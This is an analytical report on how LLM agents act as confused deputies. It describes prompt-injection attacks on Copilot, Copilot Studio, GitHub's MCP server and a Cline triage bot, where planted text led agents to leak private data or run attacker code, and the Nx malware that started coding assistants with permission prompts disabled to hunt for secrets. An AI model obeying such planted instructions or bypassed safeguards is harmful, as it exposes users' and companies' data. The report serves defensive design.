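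Ravia compares Copilot to a set-user-ID program, a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights. The email has few rights, but its sender can use Copilot to reach data he couldn't otherwise reach. The comparison describes the authority well, but the EchoLeak attacker designates his target differently from the customer at Tymshare, who had to know the name (SYSX)BILL. The attacker doesn't know which documents the company has, so he describes the kind of thing he wants and the model finds it.

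Capabilities would help less here than they did with the compiler. Copilot has good reason to read the employee's documents to answer her question. Once their text is in the model's context, the model can repeat it without a reference to the documents.

TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

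### A form in Copilot Studio

Companies use another Microsoft product, Copilot Studio, to build their own agents. Capsule Security found that an attacker could put instructions in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing company information. When an agent processed the form, it followed the instructions and sent company data to the attacker.

According to *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious in Capsule's tests, but the data still left through Outlook because the agent had permission to send email.

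Claw Times reports that Capsule told Microsoft about the flaw on 24 November 2025 and that Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. Microsoft then listed the flaw as CVE-2026-21520 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The entry, Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 and states that an attacker didn't need to log in. Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that recorded no exploitation.

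CSO Online (2026) reports that Capsule also found a prompt injection flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. Salesforce said it had fixed the specific scenario and made human confirmation the default when an agent acts by email. The confirmation is the more interesting change because it applies to anything the agent tries to send, including messages caused by a previously unseen attack.

### What happens after a patch

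In February 2025, before either of those disclosures, researchers at Zenity Labs reported a similar problem with a customer service agent they had built in Copilot Studio. The agent responded to incoming email, and an attacker's message could make it leak the data it had access to. Microsoft issued a fix within two months, according to an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance. The researchers' attack stopped working. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but the researchers' tests suggested that it was mainly a classifier that recognised their text. If so, agents of this kind still read strangers' email with the same access as before. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* warns that any untrusted source connected to an agent can carry an injection.

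In December 2026, Cato AI Labs (formerly Aim Labs) published three new attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that started with an email and needed no click. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data could leave through an image address, a link in a saved file, or code. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic that should have prevented one of these routes, but the block failed. Microsoft patched all three attacks between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real-world use.

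Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial reason to publicise attacks that get past Microsoft's filters. Its reports also contain little information about how many attacks those filters stop. But they show that Microsoft had to keep closing individual attack routes while the same model went on reading strangers' email alongside private data.

Ravia's answer to EchoLeak was a guardrail that Aim Labs had developed to detect this kind of attack while the assistant runs. It may well catch attacks that Microsoft's filter misses, but it too would leave the assistant with all its access.

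### An "inherently confusable deputy"

Microsoft classifies the Copilot Studio flaw as command injection and described EchoLeak as "AI command injection". These labels put both flaws in the same family as SQL injection attacks on website databases.

Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. David C, of the National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. The owner's request and the invoice reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the invoice as data or training the model to prioritise the owner's instructions, but nothing inside the model enforces the distinction between instructions and data.

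*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse" and treats it as the main mechanism behind prompt injection through documents.

David C therefore recommends thinking of prompt injection as exploiting an "inherently confusable deputy". In his view, developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. He warns that SQL injection caused a decade of data leaks because developers had built databases into many websites before they dealt with the problem, and that the same could happen with AI.

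He is right about the model, but the difference from classical deputies is smaller than it sounds. Capabilities would have left the customer with no way to designate BILL, even though Hardy's compiler would have been no better at recognising a bad file name. The same approach works with a model. If the company's `pay` tool could send money only to `N-1`, the model could not pay `M-9` even if it treated everything in the invoice as true.

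David C's practical advice is consistent with this view. He tells designers to limit what the system can do with ordinary code and to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

The rule stops the invoice fraud because the attacker has no right to pay from the company's account, so an assistant reading his invoice doesn't either. But Northgate also has no such right, so the assistant couldn't pay genuine invoices. The owner wants the assistant to act on a document from outside the company, so something has to decide which parts of the document to rely on. This problem didn't arise with the compiler, because it read customers' programs only to translate them, and nothing in a program's text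 affected which file the compiler opened.

The model's weakness can also be exploited where there is no deputy. Xu and colleagues also describe instruction boundary collapse as the main mechanism of jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. A user who persuades a chatbot to write a forbidden joke hasn't used anyone else's authority over a file or an account.

### When only the amount or the summary changes

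Suppose the company has limited the `pay` tool to `N-1`, but Northgate is dishonest and writes £48,000 on the invoice instead of £4,800. The assistant then pays the right supplier too much. Rajani and colleagues would call this a value attack. Karp wouldn't call it a confused deputy attack, because Northgate didn't choose the resource.

Where that line falls depends partly on how the company divides its authority. With the original tool, a single token covers payments to anybody, and the money always comes from the same account, so someone could argue that `M-9` is also just a value. If the company instead creates a separate permission for each supplier, choosing an account to pay means choosing a permission, and the attacker can choose only from the permissions that exist.

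The company could go further and create a permission for one payment of £4,800 to `N-1`. That would also stop the inflated invoice, but somebody would have to know the correct amount beforehand, for example from the original order. If the amount appears only in the invoice, the company would create the narrower permission with the attacker's number in it.

An attacker can also succeed without getting the assistant to use any tool. The invoice might contain hidden text that leads the assistant to tell the owner, falsely, that Northgate has confirmed its new account by phone. The owner then opens her banking app and pays `M-9` herself. Limits on the `pay` tool don't prevent this, because the assistant never calls it. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that ScopeGate, the paper's program for checking tool calls, doesn't control the text that a model shows its user.

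Whether David C's recruitment example is a confused deputy attack depends on how the system uses the candidate's score. If the hidden sentence in the CV only raises the score, it misleads a recruiter who still makes the decision. If the system automatically invites everyone above a certain score, the same sentence gets it to use the recruiter's authority on the candidate's behalf.

### How often do models comply?

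Mellafe Zuvic's June 2026 paper summarises tests of 27 models from a companion study by the same author. The attacker's text asked for an action that the user hadn't authorised, and presented it as something the user's task required. An attack counted as successful if the model attempted the unauthorised tool call or revealed a planted secret. The tests ran in a sandbox, so no real money or data could leave.

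On average, 12 cheaper models made the attempt in 60.3% of trials and 15 flagship models in 18.9%. Individual models varied widely:

| Model | Group | Trials with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | Cheaper | 100% |
| glm-4.5-air | Cheaper | 100% |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Cheaper | 98% |
| glm-5.2 | Flagship | 8.7% |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | Flagship | 0% |

These figures measure attempts, and an attempt does damage only if the surrounding software carries it out. The comparison between the two groups has no paired confidence intervals, and some flagship models also scored high. All the figures come from one independent researcher, who also built a product-like defence against the attacks. The models in the cheaper group are priced low enough for heavy use, but that doesn't show that companies run their agents on them. The sweep doesn't cover models released after June.

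The wording of an attack greatly affects whether a model complies. In separate tests, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude request with one that presented the same action as part of the user's task. The model gemma-3-12b-it never complied with the crude request but attempted the action in 57.1% of trials when it was presented as part of the task. For mistral-large, the rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9%. A developer who tests only obvious attacks could therefore conclude that a model is much safer than it is.

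The effect isn't universal. Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, attempted the action more often in English when the wording was task-related, but less often in Spanish, where the rate fell from 24% to 4%. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim that the model is more robust in Spanish, having tested a compressed version and extracted its tool calls from ordinary text.

The test closest to the invoice example used a copy of a payment agent that works over WhatsApp. The attacker disguised a request to change where payouts went as a routine update from a finance department. Both gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air attempted the change in all ten trials. These two models had the highest rates in the table, so other models might do better.

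A low rate still leaves an attacker with good odds if he can keep trying. If each new email had an independent 8.7% chance of getting the model to make an attempt, the rate measured for glm-5.2, ten emails would give him about a 60% chance of at least one. Even a measured rate of zero leaves some doubt, because a model that makes no attempts in 50 trials could still have a true rate of almost 6%.

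## Whose authority should govern when an agent serves several people?

In the earlier example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, an employee may be able to see everyone's salaries just by asking the company's agent, because the agent queries the database with its own service account (an account that belongs to software instead of a person). The agent does what its user asked, and no outsider has planted any text.

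The framework describes permissions as a set $R$ of pairs. If (user A, calendar A) is in $R$, user A may open that calendar, and if (user A, calendar B) isn't, she may not open the other one. The agent has pairs of its own, so a request can go wrong whenever

$$(\text{user},\text{resource})\notin R\quad\text{and}\quad(\text{agent},\text{resource})\in R.$$

An agent that uses a resource its user can't access creates a risk, but the use isn't always harmful. Hardy's compiler did this every time it recorded statistics, and an agent that finds meeting times may need to read calendars that its user can't. The harm comes when the user learns what the resource contains or gets to choose how it changes.

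According to the framework, an agent's action is secure only if it has four properties, and the salary request can satisfy three of them. The instruction comes from a logged-in user (source authorization), the agent pursues the goal that the user set (task alignment), and the query serves that goal (action alignment). The request fails only the fourth, data isolation, which requires information to flow only where permissions allow. A filter that looks for instructions from unauthorized sources would therefore not flag the request.

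### A medical assistant with one careless tool

The security company Quarkslab built a deliberately vulnerable medical assistant to demonstrate this failure. A patient called John Doe, whose patient number is 1, logs in and asks the assistant about his records. The model can call a tool that fetches a medical history. Here is the tool in simplified form, followed by two repairs:

```
history(patient_id):                     # vulnerable
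    return database.records(patient_id)

history(patient_id):                     # repair 1
    if patient_id != session.user_id: refuse
    return database.records(patient_id)

history():                               # repair 2
    return database.records(session.user_id)
```

With the vulnerable tool, John asked for another patient's history by number and got it. Quarkslab then added a sentence to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, saying that the model could only access the logged-in patient's records. The same request now failed. But when John submitted a web page about a diabetes study, with a hidden comment asking for everything on patient 2, the assistant printed that patient's data.

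Both repairs take the decision away from the model. The first compares the requested number with the logged-in patient's number, which the application keeps in the session. The second removes the number from the tool call, so the model can't request anyone else's records. Quarkslab repeated the hidden-comment attack with the original, weaker system prompt, and the repaired tool blocked it.

The demonstration used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and newer models may well ignore such a crude comment more often. Fewer attacks would then reach the tool, but a repaired tool returns the same result however often the model calls it. The second repair is simpler and leaves less room for mistakes, though it wouldn't suit a doctor with forty patients or a parent asking about a child. For them, the tool would have to look up whose records the logged-in person may read.

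### Password resets at Instagram

Verifying identity was harder for Meta's support assistant, because people locked out of their accounts can't log in to prove who they are. In March 2026, Meta announced that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and that the assistant could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

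Attackers named someone else's Instagram account but gave their own email address. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system should have rejected an address that didn't match the account. Because of a bug, it sent the password reset link to the attacker instead. The attacker could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

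Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May. The total is probably somewhat high. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, Meta counted accounts without two-factor authentication that had their passwords reset through the tool and that attackers had probably entered. Some of the people who entered these accounts may have been the real owners. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that one hijacked account, which had belonged to the Obama White House, briefly showed pro-Iranian images.

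Some press reports conflict with Meta's account. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites security researchers who said the method worked even against two-factor authentication. It also cites 404 Media's finding that people on Telegram had discussed the flaw since March. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* adds that users reported losing accounts on 2 June, a day after a Meta spokesman said the company had fixed the problem. Meta's letter is the better source on how the attack worked, since the company could inspect its own code and was reporting to a state official. The starting date is less certain, because discussion on Telegram could have preceded the first break-in Meta found.

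Meta turned the tool off, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made affected users prove their identity before using their accounts. It promised to repair the address check before bringing the tool back, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. On 12 June, Meta told users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that it had fixed the bug.

Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, describes the attackers as tricking the chatbot. Meta insisted that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate code path. This explanation is consistent with the rest of the letter, though it sounds like an excuse. It doesn't help Meta much, because the assistant could start a reset for any account and the software behind it let a stranger choose where the link went. A more cautious model might have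 refused some requests, but a conversation gives it little basis for distinguishing an owner with a new email address from a thief who claims to be one.

A tool that accepted only the account name and always sent the link to the address on file would have stopped this attack in the same way as Quarkslab's second repair. However, it would not have helped owners who had lost access to that address. They need another way to prove their identity before the software accepts a new address.

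### The agent's rights, the user's rights, or what they share

The vulnerable medical tool acts with the agent's rights, so every patient can access whatever the agent can. An agent could instead act with the rights of whoever is asking. That solves the problem in the salary and medical records examples, but it can give an agent far more authority than the job requires, since most people are allowed to do many things in their own accounts.

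It also ignores the operator. Surapani and colleagues point out that a user may ask for something the operator's policy prohibits, and that an operator may offer tools which a particular user isn't entitled to use. A stricter rule therefore allows only what the user, the operator and the task all permit. If $U$ is the set of actions open to the user, $O$ the set that the operator allows the agent, and $T$ the set that the task calls for, the agent may perform an action $a$ only if

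$$a\in U\cap O\cap T.$$

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's assistant to explain her latest blood test. The assistant's service account can read everybody's records, but the clinic hasn't given it permission to close accounts. The three rules produce different results:

| Action | Agent's rights | Patient's rights | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read her latest blood test | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
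| Read another patient's record | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Read her psychiatric notes | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Close her account | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

The rule should consider the task as well as the patient's access rights. She may read the psychiatric notes whenever she likes, but the agent doesn't need them to explain a blood test. If a document she uploads contains hidden instructions to fetch the notes, checking only her access rights won't stop the agent from fetching them.

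The set $T$ is the hardest of the three to write down. "Explain my latest blood test" points to one record, but "help me prepare for my appointment" could reasonably involve all of them. If a model works out $T$ after reading the uploaded document, whoever wrote the document can also influence which actions the task seems to need.

Using the intersection of permissions can also block useful work. An employee who asks whether a colleague is free at three o'clock may not have permission to read the colleague's calendar, so the agent couldn't check it for her. The company could let every employee call a tool, `free(person, time)`, that reads the calendar and returns only yes or no. The tool would still be a deputy with more authority than its callers, but each call would reveal only whether one person is free at one time.

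Somebody who asks about every half-hour of the week can combine those facts to reconstruct when the colleague is busy. Checking each call doesn't limit what a long series of permitted calls reveals unless the software keeps count of them. Surapani and colleagues name "aggregation bounds" as one of the two main unresolved gaps in current designs, along with enforcement while an agent runs.

### Five people in a channel

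In the cases so far, only the person who asks the question sees the answer, but when a company puts an assistant in a group chat, other people see it too.

Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eli share a channel with an assistant. Only Ana and Ben are allowed to read a plan to reorganise the company. Ana types, "What does the plan say about the support team?" The request passes the intersection rule because Ana is allowed to read the document, the company allows the assistant to search documents, and the task requires this document. The assistant posts a correct answer in the channel, and Chloe learns that her team is closing.

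The software made the right decision about reading the plan but never made one about posting the answer. Let $A$ be the set of people who can see a message $m$, and $D(m)$ the set of documents that influenced it. The assistant should post the message only if

$$(a,d)\in R\quad\text{for every } a\in A\text{ and every } d\in D(m).$$

In the channel, $A$ contains all five people, and the check fails because Chloe has no right to the plan. In a private message to Ana, $A$ contains only Ana and the check succeeds. The assistant could therefore answer her privately and post nothing in the channel. A carelessly worded public refusal, such as "I can't discuss the plan to close the support team here," would also reveal the answer.

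A simpler design would let the assistant read only what everyone in the channel may read. That's safe as long as the membership stays the same, and the software doesn't have to track documents through the model. But the assistant then can't use the plan at all when Ana or Ben asks from the channel, even if it could have replied privately.

The set $A$ is hard to determine because it includes people who read the answer later or outside the channel. A new employee who joins next week and can scroll back through old messages is part of the audience for today's answer, and so is anyone who receives an automatic email summary of the channel. A company could hide earlier messages from new members, or check their permissions before showing those messages.

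It's also difficult to determine $D(m)$. Once the plan's text is in the model's context, the software can't reliably tell which sentences of a later answer drew on it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* treats the tracing of inputs to their sources as an oracle, a function that defines what a defence would need to know, though it may not be possible to compute perfectly. The cautious substitute is to count every document in the context as an influence. After reading the plan, the assistant would then refuse to post some harmless answers, such as the date of the office party.

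An assistant's memory can carry the problem into later conversations. Suppose Ana asks about the plan privately on Monday, and the assistant saves a summary. On Tuesday, Chloe asks it privately what might affect her team this year. The assistant could reveal the plan from its summary without opening the document, so a check on opening documents wouldn't prevent the leak. The summary needs the same access restrictions as the plan, or the assistant needs a separate memory for each person.

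In March, an in-house agent at Meta exposed sensitive user data to people inside the company who did not have permission to see it, according to a report by The Information cited in Tangermann's *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (2026).

Ana might tell the assistant to post the answer anyway. It should do so only if she has permission to share the plan, because the right to read a document doesn't always include the right to share it. If Ana owns the plan, she can decide to tell her colleagues, but if she merely has access to it, her request shouldn't override the owner's restrictions. No check on the assistant would stop her from typing the answer into the channel herself, but she would then be sharing it knowingly, whereas she may have forgotten who else was there when she asked the assistant.

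### Two graphs for one request

Surapani and colleagues offer a way to keep these questions apart. They arrange the parties to an agent's action in five layers, which they call the principal hierarchy:

| Layer | Party | In the channel example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human users or data subjects | Ana, and the people the plan is about |
| 1 | Operator | The company |
| 2 | Orchestrator agent, which plans the work | The assistant |
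| 3 | Sub-agents, which do parts of it | A search agent that the assistant starts |
| 4 | Tool endpoints, where actions take effect | The document store and the chat service |

They use "principal" broadly, for any party whose authority, identity, obligations or accountability matter to the tool call. Treating the assistant as a principal in this sense doesn't mean trusting it, and they say software should evaluate the assistant's proposed actions like anyone else's.

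The layers describe who passes authority to whom. Surapani and colleagues call this the delegation graph and distinguish it from the provenance graph, which records where information came from and where it can go. For Ana's question, the two graphs contain these paths:

```
delegation:    Ana -> company -> assistant -> search agent -> document store
information:   document store -> search agent -> assistant -> chat service -> Chloe
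```

Every step of the first path can be valid even when the last step of the second is a leak. A system that records only delegation would show that Ana was entitled to ask and that each agent acted for her. It would have no entry for Chloe, because she made no request.

Tool endpoints appear in both graphs. An agent needs authority to read an inbox, for example, and the inbox contains text written by strangers. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the software that checks a tool call to consult both graphs. It would look up the available authority in the delegation graph, then use the provenance graph to decide whether the text that prompted the call should be able to use that authority.

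In a well-formed system, they say, authority can only shrink as it passes down the layers. Sub-agents can easily break this rule because they may have their own credentials. If the search agent has a service account that can read every document, and sees only that the assistant sent the query, the salary problem returns one layer down. To prevent this, the assistant would have to tell the search agent that it is working for Ana, and the search agent or the document store would have to check her rights.

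The numbering is less helpful for deciding whose authority wins. Layer 0 is supposed to be the source of legitimate authority, but Ana didn't give the company its rights over the plan. At Instagram, the person requesting a reset didn't give Meta the power to change anybody's password. Layer 0 also includes both John Doe, who asked for a medical record, and patient 2, whose record it was. Their interests are opposed, and the conflict can be settled by the clinic's records of who may read what, but not by the order of the layers.

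### When the people in charge disagree

Under the intersection rule, the assistant settles many conflicts by refusing. If Ana wants the assistant to disclose the plan to Chloe but company policy forbids it, the assistant doesn't disclose it. Refusing is usually a sensible default for disclosure, because the assistant can still share the information later but can't undo a disclosure.

For other decisions, refusing to act favours one side. Suppose Ana tells the assistant to cancel Friday's meeting and Ben tells it to keep the meeting. If the assistant acts only when both agree, the meeting goes ahead, as Ben wanted. In a larger channel, anybody could block a change by objecting. Somebody has to decide beforehand who controls the meeting, for example by making Ana its organiser. The calendar can then accept a cancellation from her and refuse one from Ben, and the assistant doesn't have to judge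 which of them is more important.

The companies that develop models have published rules about whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out a chain of command that puts OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from developers (called operators in this report), then instructions from users. By default, instructions in a tool's output or a quoted document have no authority.

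Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also has three main kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators and users. It compares an operator to a fairly trusted employer. Operators can restrict what users may do or give them more latitude, up to the operator's own level of trust, but they can't direct the model to work against the users it is serving. When several users share a conversation, an operator can tell the model that one has authority over a project's design and another over its resources, and the model should take instructions from each within their own area.

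These documents settle many questions about which instructions a model should follow. If an operator limits an assistant to billing questions and a user asks for a poem, the operator's limit normally prevails. The documents can also guide a model where no access list applies, such as when it must decide whether to mention a delicate subject in front of a group. But neither document determines whether Chloe may read the reorganisation plan. That depends on the company's permissions, which can change at any time.

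Putting those permissions in the operator's instructions doesn't enforce them either. Quarkslab's second system prompt did this by restricting the assistant to the logged-in patient's records. Under either company's ranking, the operator's sentence outranks John's request, and the comment hidden in the web page has no authority. The model followed the comment anyway. Developers train models to follow a ranking, which makes compliance more likely, but the database behind the vulnerable tool would return any record the model requested.

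A model can also follow the ranking correctly and still serve the wrong person. In the channel, the software might pass all five people's messages to the model as user messages, with each sender's name in front as ordinary text. If Chloe begins a message with "Ana:", the model can't reliably tell who wrote it. The chat service records which account sent the message, so the software can look up Chloe's rights from that account without relying on the model to identify her.

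## What authority does a coding agent inherit from the developer's machine?

A coding agent reads and edits a project's files and runs commands, such as the project's tests. Developers often start one from a terminal, and the operating system then runs it under the developer's user identity, as it does with `cp`. The agent's software may require the developer's approval before it runs a command, but the operating system lets that command open files without further approval. The agent therefore has ambient authority over nearly everything the developer has set up on the machine.

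### What a program in the terminal can use

On most developers' machines, a program started in a terminal can use some or all of these without a password:

| What it finds | Where | What a request made with it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The developer's home directory | Other projects, private documents, saved settings |
| Environment variables | A copy that each new program receives | Whatever service each key or password belongs to, such as a company database |
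| SSH keys | `~/.ssh`, or a background program that holds them | Every server that accepts the developer's key |
| Cloud profile | A settings folder such as `~/.aws` | Whatever the developer's cloud role allows, including deleting servers |
| GitHub login | GitHub's command-line tool, `gh` | The developer's private code, and often the employer's |
| Package-publishing token | `~/.npmrc` | The computers of everyone who installs the developer's packages |
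| Local network | The machine's own connection | Test databases with no password, and internal pages that outsiders can't open |

A passphrase on an SSH key may not stop a coding agent from using the key. Many developers unlock the key once and leave it with a background program that signs login requests. By default, it signs for any program that runs as the same user, so the agent can log in to a server without reading the key.

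Writing a file can do as much harm as reading one. Opening a terminal runs the commands in a startup file such as `~/.zshrc`. If an agent adds a command to that file, the command runs later, outside any limits that applied to the agent.

The publishing token probably has the widest reach. Many JavaScript developers share code through npm, a public registry of packages, and a new release can run on the computers of people who have never heard of its author.

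Agents also add credentials to the machine. An MCP server needs a credential for the service it connects to, and the server's documentation often recommends storing it in a configuration file. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, reported in 2026 finding 24,008 different secrets in the MCP configuration files it studied.

An MCP server on a developer's machine is an ordinary program, so it can usually read their SSH keys even if its only job is to look up the weather. Surapani and colleagues cite work by Bühler and colleagues showing that MCP servers frequently run with broad access to the machine.

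### How strangers reach the agent

Developers routinely work with other people's material. A repository, which holds a project's files and their history, may contain a stranger's comments, documentation and instructions for coding agents. Some agents load these instructions when they start. If the repository is public on GitHub, anyone with an account can usually open an issue (a bug report or request), which the agent may later read.

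A malicious package can do harm through its documentation and error messages, but only if the model acts on that text. It can also contain an install script, which npm runs with the developer's rights as soon as it has downloaded the package. The script can do harm without influencing the model.

### One token for public and private code

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack through GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent work with a user's repositories. The demonstration account had several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game.

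1. The attacker opens an issue on the public repository and includes instructions for an agent.
2. The user asks the agent to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent reads the attacker's issue and follows it. It fetches information from the private repositories.
4. The agent puts that information in a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository. Anyone can read it there.

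The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, along with the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The model was the then very recent Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop application.

This is a confused deputy attack. The attacker could read and write issues on the public repository but couldn't open the private repositories, and the agent opened them for him. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server could reach the private data because it operated under the user's account. The server had no bug in the usual sense, and Invariant Labs says GitHub couldn't fix the problem by changing the server alone.

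By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. A user who kept watching would have seen the agent open a private repository after a request about a public one, which should have looked odd. It might not have looked odd during a busier task in which the agent had good reasons to open several repositories.

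Invariant Labs recommends limiting each session to one repository. A monitor compares the repository and owner named in each call with those in earlier calls, and stops the agent if they differ. Under this rule, the agent in the demonstration would have read the issue but been stopped before it opened anything private.

The rule would also stop a developer from using one session to change both a library and the application that uses it. It covers only the tools on its list, so an agent that can run terminal commands may still be able to read the private repositories with the developer's `gh` login.

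A token that covers only the public repository would be a firmer limit than the monitor, because GitHub would refuse the request for private data even if the monitor missed it. Invariant Labs, which sells the monitor, objects that token permissions are often too rigid. That is a fair objection for an agent whose work changes from hour to hour.

### The Nx packages

Nx is a tool for building software projects. Its main package gets 4 million downloads a week, according to *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025). In August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of the package on npm that used developers' own AI assistants to look for secrets.

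The attacker first had to get the Nx team's publishing token. The team's advisory, which appears in a public vulnerability database as OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), traces the theft to a workflow, an automatic job that GitHub runs for a repository. This one checked the titles of pull requests, and it pasted each title into a terminal command:

```
echo "Validating PR title: <the title>"
```

The workflow ran commands embedded in a pull request's title, such as the `echo` command in `$(echo "You've been compromised")`. The Nx team had also chosen a trigger that gave the workflow a token with permission to change the Nx repository, even when a stranger opened the pull request.

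The team removed the workflow from the main branch a day after adding it, but an outdated branch still had a copy. The team believes the attacker opened a pull request against that branch. The command in the pull request's title then started the publishing workflow with altered code, which sent the npm token to the attacker.

The title-checking workflow was a confused deputy, though it involved no AI. An outsider supplied text, and the workflow used the repository's authority to carry out the instructions in it. The team knew about the flaw but thought it harmless because that workflow had no access to secrets. However, the workflow could start another one that did have access.

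On 26 August the attacker used the token to publish eight malicious versions of the main package in about two hours. npm removed them two hours after the last one was published. Some people who had never chosen to install Nx ran the malware just by opening the VS Code editor, because an Nx extension for the editor downloaded the newest version of the package to check its version number.

The install script exited on Windows. On other systems, it did the following:

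1. It copied the environment variables, got the GitHub token from `gh`, and read `~/.npmrc`.
2. It looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It started any it found, with a prompt to list files that might contain secrets, and with flags such as `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and `--yolo` to turn off the assistants' permission prompts.
3. It used the stolen GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's own account, and uploaded what it had collected.

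It also added a shutdown command to the terminal's startup files.

The assistants used a developer's authority for an attacker, but they were not confused deputies, because the script already ran as the developer and could have opened the same files itself. The assistants saved the attacker from having to write a good search program. They would have been confused deputies if the script had been running in a sandbox and had started an assistant outside it.

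The install script fits Hardy's description of a Trojan horse, and the rest was credential theft.

The assistants were of little use to the attackers. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, about half of the victims had at least one assistant installed, and the search worked in under a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Wiz links more refusals to a version of the prompt that told the assistant it was an authorised penetration tester. Some other searches failed because an account had run out of credit, while others covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

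GitGuardian (2025) reports that a third of the affected systems had an assistant, and that 95 of 366 assistants produced the file list. It says the others failed mainly because they refused. Wiz's breakdown makes that doubtful, since assistants also failed for more ordinary reasons. The two companies used different samples, which may explain why they disagree about how many victims had an assistant.

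Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that leaked through the assistants' searches. The whole leak contained more than 2,000 verified secrets, so the ordinary code in step 1 probably leaked most of them.

Two days later, attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. Almost 90% of the tokens still worked that morning, more than a day after GitHub took down the first leaked data.

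### An issue title and a stolen token

Cline is a coding agent, and its developers used another one, Claude Code, to sort incoming issues. In a post of 6 March, Willison (2026) explains that the bot ran whenever anyone opened an issue, with permission to run terminal commands and to read and write files. Its prompt included the issue's title, so an attacker could use a title that looked like an error message to tell the bot to first install a "helper tool" that was really the attacker's own code.

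*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how an attacker could get from there to Cline's users. The bot's workflow didn't have the publishing tokens, but it shared a cache with workflows that did. A cache stores downloaded files for later jobs to reuse. By putting altered files in the cache, the attacker could run code in the publishing workflow and steal its tokens.

Khan made the flaw public on 9 February. Eight days later, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), somebody used a compromised npm token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. Its only change was an install script that added another AI agent, OpenClaw, to the user's machine. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the attacker had exploited the flaw Khan described and that the release stayed up for about eight hours.

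As in the Nx attack, a deputy with the repository's authority acted on a title written by a stranger, and the attacker then used a stolen token directly. The Nx team could correct its deputy, which was a line of shell script. Cline's deputy was a language model, which nobody can reliably prevent from following instructions in a stranger's title, so Cline removed the workflow.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway that companies use to send requests to many model providers, so it often holds keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026 somebody published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported them to PyPI, found a file in the second version that ran automatically and stole credentials. Willison (2026) noted the same day that a user only had to install the second version, while the first did nothing until a program loaded it.

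LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes and that the suspected cause was a compromised security scanner in LiteLLM's build process. The official Docker image was safe because it pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, uses the incident to illustrate the dangers of confused deputies. But the malware took credentials from the machine. It didn't make LiteLLM misuse its keys, and no model or agent had to make a bad decision. Hartman is right that storing so many keys in one place made the theft worse, but cites an estimate of 500,000 affected corporate identities without naming a source.

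Stealing a secret and getting a deputy to use it are different attacks that need different defences. Keeping valuable secrets off the machine prevents the theft. An attacker who works through a deputy never needs to obtain the secret, so something has to check what the deputy is asked to do with it.

### Sandboxes

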